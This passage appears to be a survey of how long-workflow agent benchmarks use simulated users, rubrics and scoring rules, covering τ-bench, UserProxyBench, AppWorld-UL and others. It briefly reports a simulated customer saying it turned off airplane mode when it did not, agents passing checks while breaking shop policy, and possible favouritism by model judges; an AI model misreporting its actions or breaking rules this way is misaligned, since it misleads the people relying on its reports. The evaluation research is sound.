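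All 1,537 checks are scripts, and a task's score is the weight of the checks passed divided by the total weight. The team admitted a task only if two reruns of its checks on the same saved state gave identical results. This screens out inconsistent checks, but it doesn't catch a faulty script that gives the same wrong result both times.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average score, 75.8%, while Opus 4.6 fully completed the most tasks, 20%. Across seven models, agents failed 31.6% of all checks. They failed 56.5% of checks on whether they had noticed a silent change and 53.6% of checks on whether they had entered their result in the right service. The second figure shows why checking state is useful, since a grader that read only the agent's written summary could easily miss that an entry was never made.

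On the 73 tasks that last three days, six of the seven models scored lower on the second day than on the first. Opus 4.6, for example, fell from 80.6% to 69.0%. *ClawMark* attributes the drop to the first outside change. That may be right, but the second day also brings different work, and mistakes from the first day may still lower an agent's score. The failures on silent changes are more direct evidence, though only 45 checks have that label.

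### If nothing breaks and nobody interrupts

In 98 of *OSWorld 2.0*'s 108 workflows, no message arrives to change the task while the agent works. It is hard to tell from the other ten whether success in these 98 predicts success in a busy office. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each fully completed three of the ten, about twice their overall rates, but their partial scores on the ten were slightly below average. Ten tasks are too few to support a conclusion, and they differ from the rest in other ways. Some successes also don't show that an agent can cope with change. For example, GPT-5.5 passed a task built around a fast-moving browser game by writing a script that monitored the screen and pressed the keys.

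Gaia2's timed tasks provide a cleaner comparison, since GPT-5 failed all of them until the researchers removed the delay caused by the model's thinking. A simulation that waits for the agent evidently measures a different ability from the one needed for work with deadlines of a few minutes. A similar experiment could test interruptions by running the purchase-order task twice, once with all the manager's messages present at the start and once with them arriving midway. Any difference in results would come from the timing, since the agent would need to reach the same final form in both runs.

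A static workplace therefore probably overstates how well agents would do in jobs where plans change during the day. But simulated changes can also bias the results. *ClawMark* ties every silent change to at least one check, so rereading everything each morning and acting on whatever is new is a good strategy. In a real office, most new messages have nothing to do with the task, and a colleague who replaces a table of rates will often mention it. The benchmark may therefore penalize agents too heavily for missing unannounced changes, while hardly testing whether they can ignore irrelevant ones.

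Breakdowns are harder to include in a simulated workplace. Agents on the public web also face the blocked pages and changed layouts that spoiled the first OSWorld's scores. Local copies of websites remove these problems, which makes scores more repeatable but the work easier. Designers could restore some of this difficulty by making a local website fail at the same point for every agent. This would test recovery without making scores depend on the state of the internet on the day of the test.

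## Simulated users and how they differ from people

The simulated users in these workplaces vary in how much they interact with the agent. A simulated *customer* opens with a request and gradually reveals the details. A simulated *colleague* responds only when the agent asks something, like the user in OSWorld 2.0. A simulated *reviewer* comments on drafts, as in AgencyBench.

The simulated customer has the most freedom, because it chooses what to mention, whether to accept an offer and when to end the conversation. The colleague mainly has to recognise whether it knows the answer to a question. The reviewer judges work, so it can mislead an agent about quality as well as about facts.

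### A customer with private instructions

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, created the model for most later simulated customers. Their benchmark has 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline. In one of the shop tasks, the customer is Mei Davis:

1. The simulated customer receives private instructions. Davis wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she wants whichever saves more money, but she also wants to know both amounts. The instructions add that she is in debt, sad and very brief.
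2. The agent receives the shop's policy and 15 tools for reading and changing its database. The policy lets a customer return or exchange items from a delivered order only once, so Davis has to choose.
3. The two models exchange messages. The customer doesn't see the agent's tool calls, and the agent doesn't see the instructions.
4. The customer ends the conversation by producing a stop marker.
5. A script compares the final database with the only correct one, in which Davis has returned the bottle. It also searches the agent's messages for "54.04" and "41.64", the two possible savings. The agent passes only if both checks succeed.

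This check works only if the instructions allow a single outcome. If they left out the payment method, for example, the simulated customer might choose differently each time. Yao and colleagues therefore ran each shop task more than 40 times, examined those with low success rates and reworded ambiguous instructions, which gave the customer unusually settled preferences. Yao and colleagues also point out that an agent can pass the check while breaking the rules, for instance by making the return before Davis has confirmed it.

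In τ-bench (2024), GPT-4 played the customer, and GPT-4o, as the agent, completed about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Because the wording of a conversation varies from run to run, τ-bench also introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at the same task.

### A customer with a phone

In technical support, the customer has to do some of the work. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) adds a telecom company whose simulated customers each have a simulated phone. The customer can use 30 functions on the phone, half of which change something, while the agent has 13 functions in the company's own systems. If mobile data has stopped because the phone is in airplane mode, the agent can't fix this itself and has to get the customer to check the status bar and turn airplane mode off.

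A program builds the tasks from small faults. Each fault comes with a function that causes it, the actions that repair it and a check on the final state, such as whether the phone has service. The program combined these faults into 2,285 tasks, and the benchmark uses 114 of them. The program also confirms that the problem persists until every repair is made.

The phone limits what the simulated customer can do and gives it something real to report. Barres and colleagues found errors by the simulated customer in 16% of telecom conversations and critical errors in 6%, compared with 40% and 12% for the original shop tasks.

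They also ran the telecom tasks without a customer, giving the agent control of the phone. Success rates were about 20 percentage points higher than when the agent had to guide a customer. If critical errors were equally common in those runs, they could account for only about 6 of the 20 points. Most of the gap probably comes from the difficulty of explaining, asking and waiting for someone else to act.

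### Following the script

A simulated customer can fail by departing from its instructions or by behaving unlike a person, and it can do one without the other.

*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) tested the first. It kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and had seven models in turn play the customer in 375 tasks from the shop, the airline, the telecom company and a bank. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote four to eight criteria for each task from the customer's instructions, and GPT-5.6 Sol checked the criteria. Opus 4.8 then graded each conversation, counting it as faithful only if the customer met every criterion.

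| Model playing the customer | Agent's mean reward | Faithful conversations | Faithful in the shop | Faithful in telecom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.796 | 86.4% | 92.9% | 71.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.784 | 77.8% | 91.2% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.779 | 61.2% | 64.6% | 25.4% |
| Gemma 31B | 0.737 | 84.5% | 88.6% | 78.1% |
| Gemma 26B | 0.720 | 75.9% | 86.8% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.720 | 75.2% | 77.9% | 73.7% |
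| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.644 | 59.9% | 71.7% | 32.5% |

The reward is 1 for a passed task and 0 for a failed one, so the average reward is the success rate. The same agent appears to succeed on between 64% and 80% of tasks, depending on which model simulates the customer. One simulator, GPT-5.4 mini, accounts for half of this difference. The other six are within 7.6 points of one another, and with only one run per task, some of that spread is probably chance.

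In 24.4% of the runs that the agent passed, the simulated customer broke its instructions. The most common fault was volunteering information, although every customer was instructed to wait until the agent asked. One telecom customer opened with "I'm John Smith, by the way. My number is 555-123-2002." Volunteering changed the pass rate by only about 4 points on average, sometimes raising it and sometimes lowering it. But in successful runs where the customer volunteered information, the agent made 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked 0.26 fewer questions on average, so it earned the same credit for less work.

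Simulated customers that abandoned the goal or accepted a forbidden outcome lowered the pass rate far more, by about 51 points, but they were much rarer. The agent's score is therefore a poor way to screen simulators, because it hardly changes when they commit their most common fault. In telecom, the agent earned the same reward, 0.947, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 mini as customers, though only 47% of Sonnet's conversations were faithful, compared with 74% of GPT-4.1 mini's. In another run that the agent passed, Gemma 26B said it was turning off airplane mode but never did.

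These fidelity figures depend on a model judge that also wrote the criteria, and a single author checked a small sample by hand. In telecom, the customer's actions can be checked without a judge because the phone records them. The customer failed to take a required action in 54 of 658 runs, but the judge still passed it on every criterion in 23 of those 54. The criteria or the judge evidently miss some departures from the script.

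### Resembling people

A real customer might well open with a name and phone number, so breaking the script this way can make a simulator more realistic. Finding out whether it does requires comparing the simulator with people.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people online to play the customers in all 165 τ-bench tasks. Three separate groups covered the full set, so people could be compared with other people. GPT-5.2 was the agent for both the human participants and 31 simulated customers.

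The team combined six measures into a similarity index from 0 to 100. Four concern behaviour in the conversation, one compares the agent's success rates, and one compares the ratings that customers gave the agent afterwards. For a behaviour that occurs at rate *M* in the simulator and *H* among people, the score is

100 × 2 × min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*).

People were polite in 15.3% of their turns and GPT-4o in 49.0%, so GPT-4o scores 100 × 30.6 / 64.3, or about 48, on politeness. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of any simulator:

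| Measure | People compared with people | DeepSeek-V3.1 compared with people | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style, such as politeness and length | 87.4 | 45.1 | 42.3 |
| Amount of information given | 97.9 | 86.6 | 11.3 |
| Asking for clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 13.5 |
| Reactions when things go wrong | 93.5 | 87.6 | 5.9 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 23.1 |
| Agent's success rates | 91.9 | 88.1 | 3.8 |
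| **Index (average)** | **92.7** | **76.0** | **16.7** |

About two thirds of the gap comes from style and ratings. τ-bench doesn't use customers' ratings in its score, and a polite phrase doesn't change the database that the benchmark checks. So although the index shows that simulators are easy to tell from people, it is a poor guide to how much they distort a benchmark score.

The success rates are more direct evidence. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and a higher share with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. Zhou, Sun and colleagues call this an "easy mode". Simulators tended to give more details at once, kept cooperating when the agent made mistakes and seldom complained, whereas one person wrote "This is ridiculous" and asked why the agent couldn't waive a fee. These habits plausibly explain the higher success rates, but the study didn't vary them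 one at a time to see which ones help the agent.

A simulator that lowers the agent's success rate isn't necessarily realistic either. The study included four models trained to imitate users or to sound human, and the agent did worse with all four than with people. The researchers attribute this to the models' trouble following a complicated role. UserLM-8B, for instance, sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent.

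Simulators also rated the agent more generously than people did. On scales with three to five options, GPT-5.1's ratings were 1.11 points higher than people's for seeming human and 0.83 points higher for willingness to use the agent again. But GPT-5.1 was slightly stricter about whether the task had succeeded.

People also often disagreed with the database check. They considered the task successful in 70.6% of the runs that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. People can be wrong, since a customer can't see the database and may believe an agent that wrongly reports a change. Later audits found faults in some τ-bench tasks, so the check isn't always right either.

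### Which people?

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked whether one simulator could represent different groups of people. They tested GPT-4o as the agent, on the shop tasks only. Its success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the simulated customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The results for each simulator varied by about 3.5 points between runs, so the gap of nearly nine points between the lowest and highest rates is probably real, though three runs per simulator are too few to measure its size very precisely.

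To compare simulated customers with people, the researchers sorted the tasks by how often the agent had completed them in five runs with a simulated customer. They chose three tasks from each of the six possible levels, from never to always, so the average simulated success rate was 50%. With participants in the United States, it was 45.2%. Although these averages are close, the results at individual levels differ more. With people, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of attempts at tasks it had never completed with the simulator, and in 39.0% of attempts at tasks it had completed in three of the five simulated runs.

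Some of this mismatch comes from the way the tasks were sorted. An agent that completes a task 20% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing all five runs (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so the "never" group probably includes tasks that the agent would sometimes complete if it tried again with the same simulator. Rerunning the 18 tasks with the simulator would show how much of the mismatch remains.

Comparisons between groups of people don't have this problem, because every group worked from the same pool of tasks. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% versus 33.4%, though only 22 of the Black speakers were in that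 age group. Among participants aged 18 to 34 in India, Kenya and Nigeria, success rates ranged from 43.5% to 46.2%, and the differences between countries weren't statistically significant.

The study recruited its American participants by race and dialect together, so it can't isolate the effect of wording. But a benchmark with one standard simulated customer reports a single success rate, which would hide an 11-point gap between groups.

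Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulators and 45 with people to determine who had caused the failure:

| Cause of failure | Simulated customers | People |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| Customer | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Both | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Other | 8.9% | 2.2% |

Most failures with people happened because participants misunderstood or followed only part of the instructions, so people would probably count as rather unfaithful customers by Jain and Sandhu's standard.

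This complicates both studies with people, since the participants were also playing a role. A paid participant can overlook the instruction to exchange the office chair and cause the agent to fail the task, while a customer who actually had an unwanted chair would be less likely to forget it. Real customers also do things that τ-bench's fixed instructions discourage, such as losing the order number or changing their minds halfway through. An agent's success with role-players is probably a better estimate of its success with real customers than its success with simulators, but neither measures it directly.

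### A colleague who answers only when asked

Simulated users look much more dependable in Chen, Trivedi and colleagues' *AppWorld-UL* (2026). This benchmark has 516 tasks in nine simulated apps, including ones for shopping, email and music. The designers took tasks that an agent could complete alone and changed them so that it had to consult the user. Some requests fit several items or are impossible as worded. In other tasks, the agent has to get approval before continuing.

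In one task, the user asks the agent to forward an announcement to an address that doesn't exist. The correct address is in a short list of questions and answers that only the simulated user receives. When the agent sends a message, the model playing the user checks whether it matches a question on the list. If it does, the model paraphrases the answer. Otherwise it deflects with a reply such as "Please decide it yourself". The agent gets credit only if it asked for everything on the list and left the apps in the right state.

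Chen and colleagues reviewed 312 of the simulated user's replies and found 4 wrong, or 1.3%. They also tried three models as the user, with GPT-5.5 as the agent. The agent completed 39.2% of the tasks when GPT-4.1 played the user, 44.5% with GPT-5 and 41.8% with GPT-5.5, a standard deviation of 2.2 points. Chance alone produces a standard error of about 2.2 points for a success rate near 42% on 516 tasks, so there is no clear sign that the choice of simulator mattered. However, all three simulators are OpenAI models, so this test is narrower than the one in *UserProxyBench*, which used seven customers.

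The simulator's answers were important, even though the simulator had only a small effect. The agent completed 78.1% of the tasks when it received the whole list at the start, and 12.8% when the user refused to tell it anything. In the normal setting, agents asked all the expected questions in the tasks they completed, but fewer than half in the tasks they failed. Many of the failures happened because the agent guessed and carried on when it needed to ask a question.

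### How narrow the role is

*AppWorld-UL* reports a much lower error rate than *UserProxyBench* partly because it measures errors per reply, while *UserProxyBench* measures failures per conversation. At an error rate of 1.3% per reply, about 12% of conversations with ten replies would contain at least one error (1 − 0.987¹⁰). Similarly, with an average of 5.7 criteria per task, a simulated customer who met each criterion 95% of the time would meet all of them in only about 75% of conversations, assuming independence.

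The standards differ too. Chen and colleagues judged for themselves whether a person with the same knowledge would have replied similarly. Their result is good evidence that the simulator follows its script, but weak evidence that it resembles a person, because no people played the user.

The simulated user's narrower role probably explains much of the rest, because several of the faults that Jain and Sandhu counted can hardly occur in it. A user that speaks only when the agent asks has no opening message in which to reveal a phone number, and it can't end the conversation early. The fixed list also leaves it little chance to pursue a different goal.

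The telecom tasks are an intermediate case, because the phone restricts what the customer can do but not what it can say. Barres and colleagues found fewer errors there than in the shop. Yet all seven customers in Jain and Sandhu's experiment were less faithful in telecom than in the shop, often by a wide margin. The findings may differ because of the models, or because Jain and Sandhu treated volunteered information strictly. Still, the agent's success rate varied by only 13 points between customers in telecom, compared with 30 in the shop. Limiting the customer's actions may keep scores fairly stable even when the customer says more than it should.

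A direct test would be to run the same *AppWorld-UL* tasks with two kinds of simulated user, one that can only answer questions and one that can speak at any time. If scores varied between models only with the second kind, the user's broader role would be the cause.

A narrow role also makes the simulated user less realistic. A real colleague who is told that an email is about to go out might remember the new address without being asked. They would probably also answer a sensible question that the designers hadn't anticipated, whereas the simulated user tells the agent to decide without help. *AppWorld-UL* is a good test of whether an agent asks when it should, but it can't show how the agent would handle a colleague who interrupts or rambles.

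A simpler remedy is to change the simulator's prompt, but results so far are mixed. Zhou, Sun and colleagues rewrote the prompt for GPT-5 mini to make it behave more like their participants. On 50 tasks, some of the simulator's habits became more like people's, but the similarity index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Seshadri and colleagues had more success telling simulators to be less polite, which reduced the mismatch for some of the groups the simulators had represented worst.

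### Ten faults planted in a simulated reviewer

A simulated user who reviews an agent's work needs judgement as well as a script. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied real sessions in which people worked with agents on websites, games and designs. They extracted a profile of each person's goals, requirements and manner, then had a model use it to play that person with a new agent.

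In one session, the person had asked for a YouTube channel package, including a logo and a banner. One agent produced both images, while another delivered only text prompts to paste into an image generator. The simulated reviewer called both packages "perfect", which hid the second agent's failure. In another session, the person had complained that a game overlay wasn't updating. This person had no coding background, according to the profile, but the simulated version did part of the agent's job by telling it which function calls to fix.

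Researchers have built several test suites to catch bad simulators. To find out what these suites can detect, the team deliberately planted ten faults in the reviewer, one at a time. They ran each session with and without the fault, using the same agent, and counted a fault as caught if at least one of a suite's scores was reliably lower with it. The table shows the results for three existing suites, compiled from the study's detailed scores:

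| Planted fault | SimulatorArena | VISTA | SWE-Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours one agent | missed | missed | missed |
| Stays dissatisfied however good the work is | caught | caught | caught |
| Approves broken work | caught | missed | missed |
| Stops early | missed | missed | caught |
| States every requirement at the start | caught | caught | caught |
| Pursues a different goal | missed | caught | missed |
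| Loses the list of requirements | missed | missed | caught |
| Writes in a different style | caught | missed | caught |
| Switches language | caught | caught | missed |
| Helps to debug the work | caught | caught | caught |
| **Total caught** | **6** | **5** | **6** |

The fourth suite was the behavioural part of the similarity index from the study with 451 people, and it caught none of the faults. Its designers made it for customer service, so this result doesn't undermine their earlier findings. But the result does suggest that a simulator can match people's average wording and still judge work poorly.

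Between them, the three suites in the table caught every fault except favouritism, so using several is better than relying on one. But when every reviewer in a group was told to approve broken work, the combined scores of all three suites almost always ranked that group above a sound one. This may be because a reviewer who approves everything is still pleasant, consistent and on topic.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues then built their own suite, which caught all ten faults. This result is less impressive because they designed the suite in response to the gaps they had found and tested it on the same ten faults. A fault also counted as caught if only the average score over many sessions fell. Picking out individual bad sessions is much harder. Human raters shown a sound session beside a faulty one identified the faulty one 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

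### Whether a biased simulator can still rank agents

Inflated scores from a simulator may not matter to someone who only wants to compare agents. If three agents succeed with 60%, 50% and 40% of people, and a lenient simulator adds ten points to each, their order is still correct. The order could be wrong if the simulator inflates some agents' scores more than others.

Overcooperation can do this. Suppose that agent A asks for the necessary details 90% of the time and, once it has them, completes 70% of tasks. Agent B asks only 60% of the time but completes 85% of tasks once it has the details. With people who wait to be asked, and with a simulator that volunteers everything, the invented agents would have these success rates:

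| Agent | With people | With the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 × 0.70 = 63% | 70% |
| B | 0.60 × 0.85 = 51% | 85% |

Testing with the simulator would lead to choosing the wrong agent, because the simulator removes the part of the job that B does badly. The customer studies can't show how often this happens, since their main experiments each used a single agent.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues had six simulators review the work of nine agents, using 351 real sessions, and ranked the agents by how often the simulated user accepted work or asked for corrections. They compared the results with a reference ranking based on real users' reactions in about 1,000 other sessions per agent. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the number of pairs of agents that are in the same order in both rankings, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs.

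SimulatorArena's simulator, running on GPT-5 mini, ranked the nine agents most accurately, with a τ of 0.67, meaning it ordered 30 of the 36 pairs of agents correctly. The team's own simulator, running on Claude Sonnet 5, had a τ of 0.44, or 26 pairs correct. But the team's simulator was more faithful to real users, scoring 87 to 79 for resembling them as a group and 83 to 74 for preserving each individual's goals and manner.

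A simulator can therefore be noticeably unlike real users and still put most pairs of agents in the right order. The results don't show that the less faithful simulator is better at ranking, because the two simulators differ by only four pairs in a comparison of nine agents. The reference ranking is also weakened by the use of the same model judge to label the reactions of real and simulated users. If the judge misreads certain reactions, it may do so for both groups and make the agreement look better than it is.

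Favouritism towards one agent is the most worrying bias for rankings. It could arise without anyone planting it, for example if a model favoured work by agents from its own family. It is also hard to notice, because a conversation with a favoured agent looks like one with a satisfied user. The new suite detected it because agreement with the reference ranking fell by 0.04. SimulatorArena's agreement fell by 0.03, but the uncertainty interval just reached zero, so the drop did not count as a detection.

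Both tests need a reference ranking from real users, which does not exist for a newly released agent. Collecting one for every release would remove much of the reason for using simulators. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend that developers compare all the agents with simulators, then have people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard cases. Developers would then report whether the ranking held. For the two invented agents, about 270 conversations with people per agent would give an 80% chance of detecting the true 12-point difference.

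## Rubrics, partial credit and full completion

Most long-workflow benchmarks use a rubric to define good work, whether the grader is a simulated reviewer, a model judge or a checking script. Designers choose the rubric's criteria and a rule for combining the results into one number. Both choices can change a score considerably, even if the grader applies every criterion correctly.

### From a request to a list of criteria

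A good criterion covers one thing that a grader can check. "The summary is clear, accurate and concise" covers three, so graders will disagree about how to score a summary that is accurate but long. "Clear" also needs a definition, because otherwise each grader will use their own.

Experts write some rubrics by hand. For *sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026), senior software engineers wrote 60 tasks, with requests as vague as "Make this faster", and 1,287 criteria that the agent never sees. The engineers rated most criteria by severity, from "crux" (the point of the task) through "critical" and "major" to "minor". They also wrote notes on where in the code the grader should look.

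Criteria can concern the result or the process. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the Universal Verifier, a grader for agents that use websites, which reports on both. Its process score is the points an agent earned divided by the points available. The outcome is judged separately, by whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. If an agent finds the right product but a login page blocks the purchase, the agent gets full process credit but fails on the outcome. The outcome is the better guide to how much work an agent can finish, while the process score helps show whether the agent or the website caused a failure.

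### Six criteria for a budget

Suppose that a manager asks an agent to make next year's training budget from eight attached quotes, and to write a short covering email to the finance department. A rubric might be:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| The spreadsheet has a line for each of the eight quotes | 2 |
| Every price matches its quote | 3 |
| The total equals the sum of the lines | 2 |
| The email is addressed to the finance department | 1 |
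| The email states the total from the spreadsheet | 1 |
| The email has fewer than 150 words | 1 |

A grader can check each of these criteria, but an agent could earn all ten points without attaching the spreadsheet to the email. It could also type in the total as a fixed number, which would be wrong as soon as someone changed a price. If two of the quotes are rival offers for the same course, the first criterion rewards a mistake, because a sensible budget would include only one of them. The last criterion fails a good 160-word email, though the manager asked only for a short one.

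Comparing several attempts can expose some of these gaps. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta et al., 2026) gives the example of one agent that writes formulas for a column of totals and another that pastes in the numbers. If both get the same score, the rubric lacks a criterion. But comparison can't reveal a mistake that every agent makes, such as counting both rival offers. In the paper's experiments, the method sometimes changed a rubric to accept an error that all three models shared.

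### Unfair, repetitive and easy criteria

Rubrics written by language models often include requirements that aren't in the task. In one of Rosset and colleagues' examples, the agent had to find a concert on Eventbrite and then songs by its performers on Spotify. An early rubric also required the ticket price, a link to the event and links to the songs. The agent scored 5 out of 9 and failed. Under a rubric without these extras, the same run scored 5 out of 6 and passed.

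An unstated requirement is still fair if a competent person could infer it from the request and its setting. About a quarter of the criteria in *sudo L7* check that the agent avoided a plausible mistake, such as breaking a neighbouring feature, and a good engineer would know to avoid it without being told. By contrast, AgencyBench required a button to be 96 pixels from the edge of the window, which nobody could have inferred.

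Another common fault is punishing one early error several times. One agent had to find who had the longest surname across two boy bands and report his net worth. It chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick. The Universal Verifier deducted points for the wrong name but not for then reporting Timberlake's net worth. *DRACO* (2026) gives a similar rule to a model that writes rubrics, which is that two criteria measure the same thing if one mistake would fail both. Counting an error only once makes it easier to see what went wrong, but it can also make a long run look better than it was. The user still received the wrong man's net worth, and errors that spread are a large part of what makes long work difficult. A separate outcome judgement is therefore especially important when the process score leaves out errors caused by an earlier one.

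Criteria can also fit one solution too closely. In early versions of the Universal Verifier, a model wrote the rubric and scored the run in a single step, and tended to write criteria that matched what the agent had done. Rosset and colleagues fixed this by having the model write the rubric before giving it the run.

The opposite problem is a check that accepts only the designer's solution. SpreadsheetBench v2 compares an agent's workbook with a reference copy, cell by cell. Hasanbeig and colleagues found 331 outputs in which at least 95% of the requested cells were right, and the benchmark's checker failed 141 of them. In 37 of these, the only differences were in cells that the agent had not been asked to change. One task was to replace typed-in values with formulas where appropriate. An agent replaced the number 0.053 with a link to a cell containing the same value, and the checker counted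 this as an unwanted change.

Easy criteria can inflate a score. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) warns rubric writers against criteria that a judge could mark as satisfied for a run that did nothing. Adding five such one-point criteria to the budget rubric, such as "no other file has changed", would give an agent that did nothing 5 points out of 15. Some of these criteria still matter because damaging other files is harmful, but it makes more sense to deduct points for damage than to award them for avoiding it.

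### Weights and missing essentials

A rubric can have sensible criteria but weight them wrongly. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rubric for a memo on whether to freeze a project. The rubric awards 5 points each for the filename, a reported figure and clear headings, but only 1 for the right recommendation. A memo that recommends the wrong decision can therefore score 15 out of 16, or 94%.

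They also examined 60 rubrics that experts had written for professional and command-line tasks. On average, a response could fail the essential criterion with the least weight and keep about 95% of its score. In 10 of the 48 rubrics that allowed a comparison, the less essential criteria tended to have more weight. However, a panel of five expert roles created by GPT-5.5 judged what was essential, so the result shows that a model often disagreed with the human experts about importance, and the experts may sometimes have been right.

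### How much the rubric contributes

Rosset and colleagues estimate that good rubric design alone gave roughly half of the Universal Verifier's gain in agreement with people. That agreement, measured by kappa, rose from near zero to about 0.7 over 32 experiments. They call the estimate anecdotal. It is based on the order in which one researcher made the improvements, and a change can contribute more or less depending on what is already in place. The estimate is a good reason to work on rubrics before refining a grader, but "half" is too precise to apply to other benchmarks.

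Hasanbeig and colleagues ran a more controlled test on 259 spreadsheet tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote one set of rubrics from only the request and the original workbook. It wrote a second set with more detailed instructions and access to the changes made in the reference solution. The same model then graded the same outputs with both sets. It passed 42.6% of wrong outputs with the first set and 29.5% with the second. Revising the rubrics against a single attempt helped little, so most of the improvement came from the instructions and the reference solution.

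A rubric that passes 29.5% of wrong outputs is still a weak safeguard, though the true figure may be lower because some of those outputs may have been correct. The study counted an output as wrong if fewer than 80% of the requested cells matched the reference. In an audit of 19 tasks, reviewing agents judged the reference to be wrong on 11. This error rate is probably not typical, because the study chose tasks where several models' attempts had led to rubric changes.

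### Three rules for combining the criteria

A *partial score* is the weighted share of criteria met. If criterion *i* has weight *wᵢ*, and its result *sᵢ* is 1 when the agent meets it and 0 when it doesn't, then

partial score = Σ *wᵢsᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*.

Some benchmarks give partial scores between 0 and 1. Under *full completion*, a task counts as passed only if the agent meets every required criterion. Under a *pass threshold*, it counts as passed if the partial score reaches a set level, such as 60% in AgencyBench. A benchmark can calculate all three measures from the same checks, and *ClawForge* (2026) reports both the partial score and full completion.

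The choice between partial credit and full completion can reverse a ranking. Suppose every task has ten equally weighted criteria. Agent A meets nine on every task, while Agent B meets all ten on half of the tasks and four on the rest. Agent A leads 90% to 70% under partial credit, but Agent B leads 50% to 0% when only fully completed tasks count.

| Rule | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average partial score | 90% | 70% |
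| Tasks passed at a 60% threshold | 100% | 50% |
| Tasks passed at a 90% threshold | 100% | 50% |
| Tasks passed at a 95% threshold | 0% | 50% |
| Full completion | 0% | 50% |

Moving the threshold from 90% to 95% takes agent A from a perfect result to zero. Which agent is more useful depends on which criterion A misses. Most managers would still prefer A if its emails are always slightly too long, but they might prefer B if A never attaches the spreadsheet.

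Full completion also depends on how many criteria the designers wrote. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists a legal benchmark with about 60 criteria per task, all of which an agent must meet to complete the task. An agent with an independent 98% chance of meeting each criterion would complete about 30% of the tasks (0.98⁶⁰). With ten criteria per task, it would complete about 82%. Completion rates are therefore hard to compare between benchmarks with rubrics of different lengths.

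Real rankings seem more stable than this invented one, though they do change. In *TraceDance* (2026), a looser threshold raised the pass rate on one group of tests from 8.1% to 26.8%, but Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first under every rule. In *RubricAtlas* (2026), which grades research reports, Claude stayed first under five ways of weighting two kinds of criteria, but lost first place to GLM when only the "consensus" kind counted. *ClawMark* also had different leaders by partial score and full completion.

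### The value of an almost finished job

Partial credit is most useful when agents rarely finish their tasks. In *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), runs that scored zero under an all-or-nothing rule still passed 52% to 66% of their test cases on average. Developers can use these pass rates to see whether a new model is getting closer to completing a task. The pass rates are less informative when many test cases are easy, because a weak agent can pass those too.

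The case against partial credit is clearest with payments. Suppose an agent enters the payee, amount and reference and attaches the invoice, but never confirms the payment. It might meet nine of ten criteria even though the supplier has received nothing. If it confirms the payment with one wrong digit in the account number, it also meets nine of ten, and the money may have gone to a stranger. A training budget with one wrong price is different, because someone who notices the error can fix it in a minute. An almost finished job is valuable if someone will check it and repairing it takes less time than starting again.

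A partial score doesn't measure the share of work that an employer could hand over to an agent. On *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.8 had a partial score of 54.8% but fully completed only 20.6% of the workflows. The checkpoints it met in the other workflows may not have saved anyone time.

Some benchmarks compromise by making only the essential criteria decisive. *Bank-World* (2026) sets an agent's whole score to zero if it fails a mandatory requirement. In *sudo L7*, an attempt passes only if it meets every crux and critical criterion. The 60 tasks have 374 such criteria, 203 of which cover something other than whether the code works, such as whether the agent honestly reported what it had tested. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best result in November 2026, passing 52.2% of attempts.

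This is probably the best rule for estimating what an agent can do without close supervision, because a trivial fault doesn't fail the work and good formatting can't make up for a serious one. But it gives the engineers who label the criteria a great deal of influence, since moving one criterion from "major" to "critical" can turn a pass into a failure.

### Graded subgoals in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench

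*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 46 tasks that agents carry out through a command line, such as repairing a program that detects floods in satellite images. It divides each task into subgoals. A script scores each subgoal from 0 to 1 at the end of the run, and the task's score is the weighted average of its subgoal scores. Most of the weight is on hidden tests with harder inputs, so an agent can't do well by fixing only the examples it can see.

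The study tested 17 models, none of them from Anthropic, and counted a task as passed at a score of 0.95 or higher. Of the 782 runs, 50 passed and 241 scored below 0.05. The other 491, or 62.8%, made some progress that a pass-or-fail result would not show. For example, neither Kimi K2.6 nor Grok 4.20 passed any tasks, but Kimi K2.6 averaged 0.25 and Grok 4.20 averaged 0.10. Kimi K2.6 also had five runs that scored between 0.75 and 0.95.

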